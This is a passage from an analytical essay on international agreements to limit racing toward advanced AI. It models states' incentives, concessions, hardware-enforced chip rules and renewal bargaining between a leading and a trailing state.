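A state that is already far ahead has more reason to stay out of the agreement or leave it. If the leader has an 80% chance of winning, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to it, slightly more than the agreement. It would join if it thought the risk of catastrophe was about 17% or higher. Otherwise, the trailing state could offer concessions, as Aarne and Petrie suggest. In this example, they would need to be worth at least 0.08.

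The agreement can last only if those concessions continue. A lump sum paid by the trailer on signing gives the leader no reason to stay, because the leader keeps the money even if it leaves. Mineral supplies or annual payments that end with the agreement do give it a reason. Concessions that a government can easily stop make the other side nervous at the beginning, but they also help keep both sides in the agreement later.

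The trailer has much less reason to leave in this model. In the worked example, access raises its chance of winning from 27% to 31%. With U and P unchanged, the value of racing rises only from about 0.36 to 0.42, still far below the agreement's value of 1. But the model assumes that both states value the agreement equally and that losing the race is as bad as a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state would probably rather lose to a human rival than to AI. A trailer that expected the agreement to keep it permanently in second place might also value it at much less than 1, and so be more willing to break it.

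Aarne and Petrie describe chips whose rules would expire after a set time, perhaps only a month at first, and which would lock if the states had not agreed on new ones. This would keep the rules up to date, but any state able to block a renewal could demand concessions in return for its signature. A state that had secretly found a way around the controls could refuse to sign, disabling its rivals' chips while its own kept working. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie suggest letting one state, or a majority, extend the old rules while negotiations continue.

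Two states cannot settle the renewal of an access agreement by majority vote. If the agreement expired after each round, the leader could demand better terms every time, because the trailer would usually have more to lose from an interruption. If either side could extend it indefinitely, the trailer might never let the leader end it. A possible compromise is to let either side extend the old terms once, for a few months, while they negotiate. The leader would know the most it could be forced to reveal, and the trailer would not lose access suddenly during a dispute.
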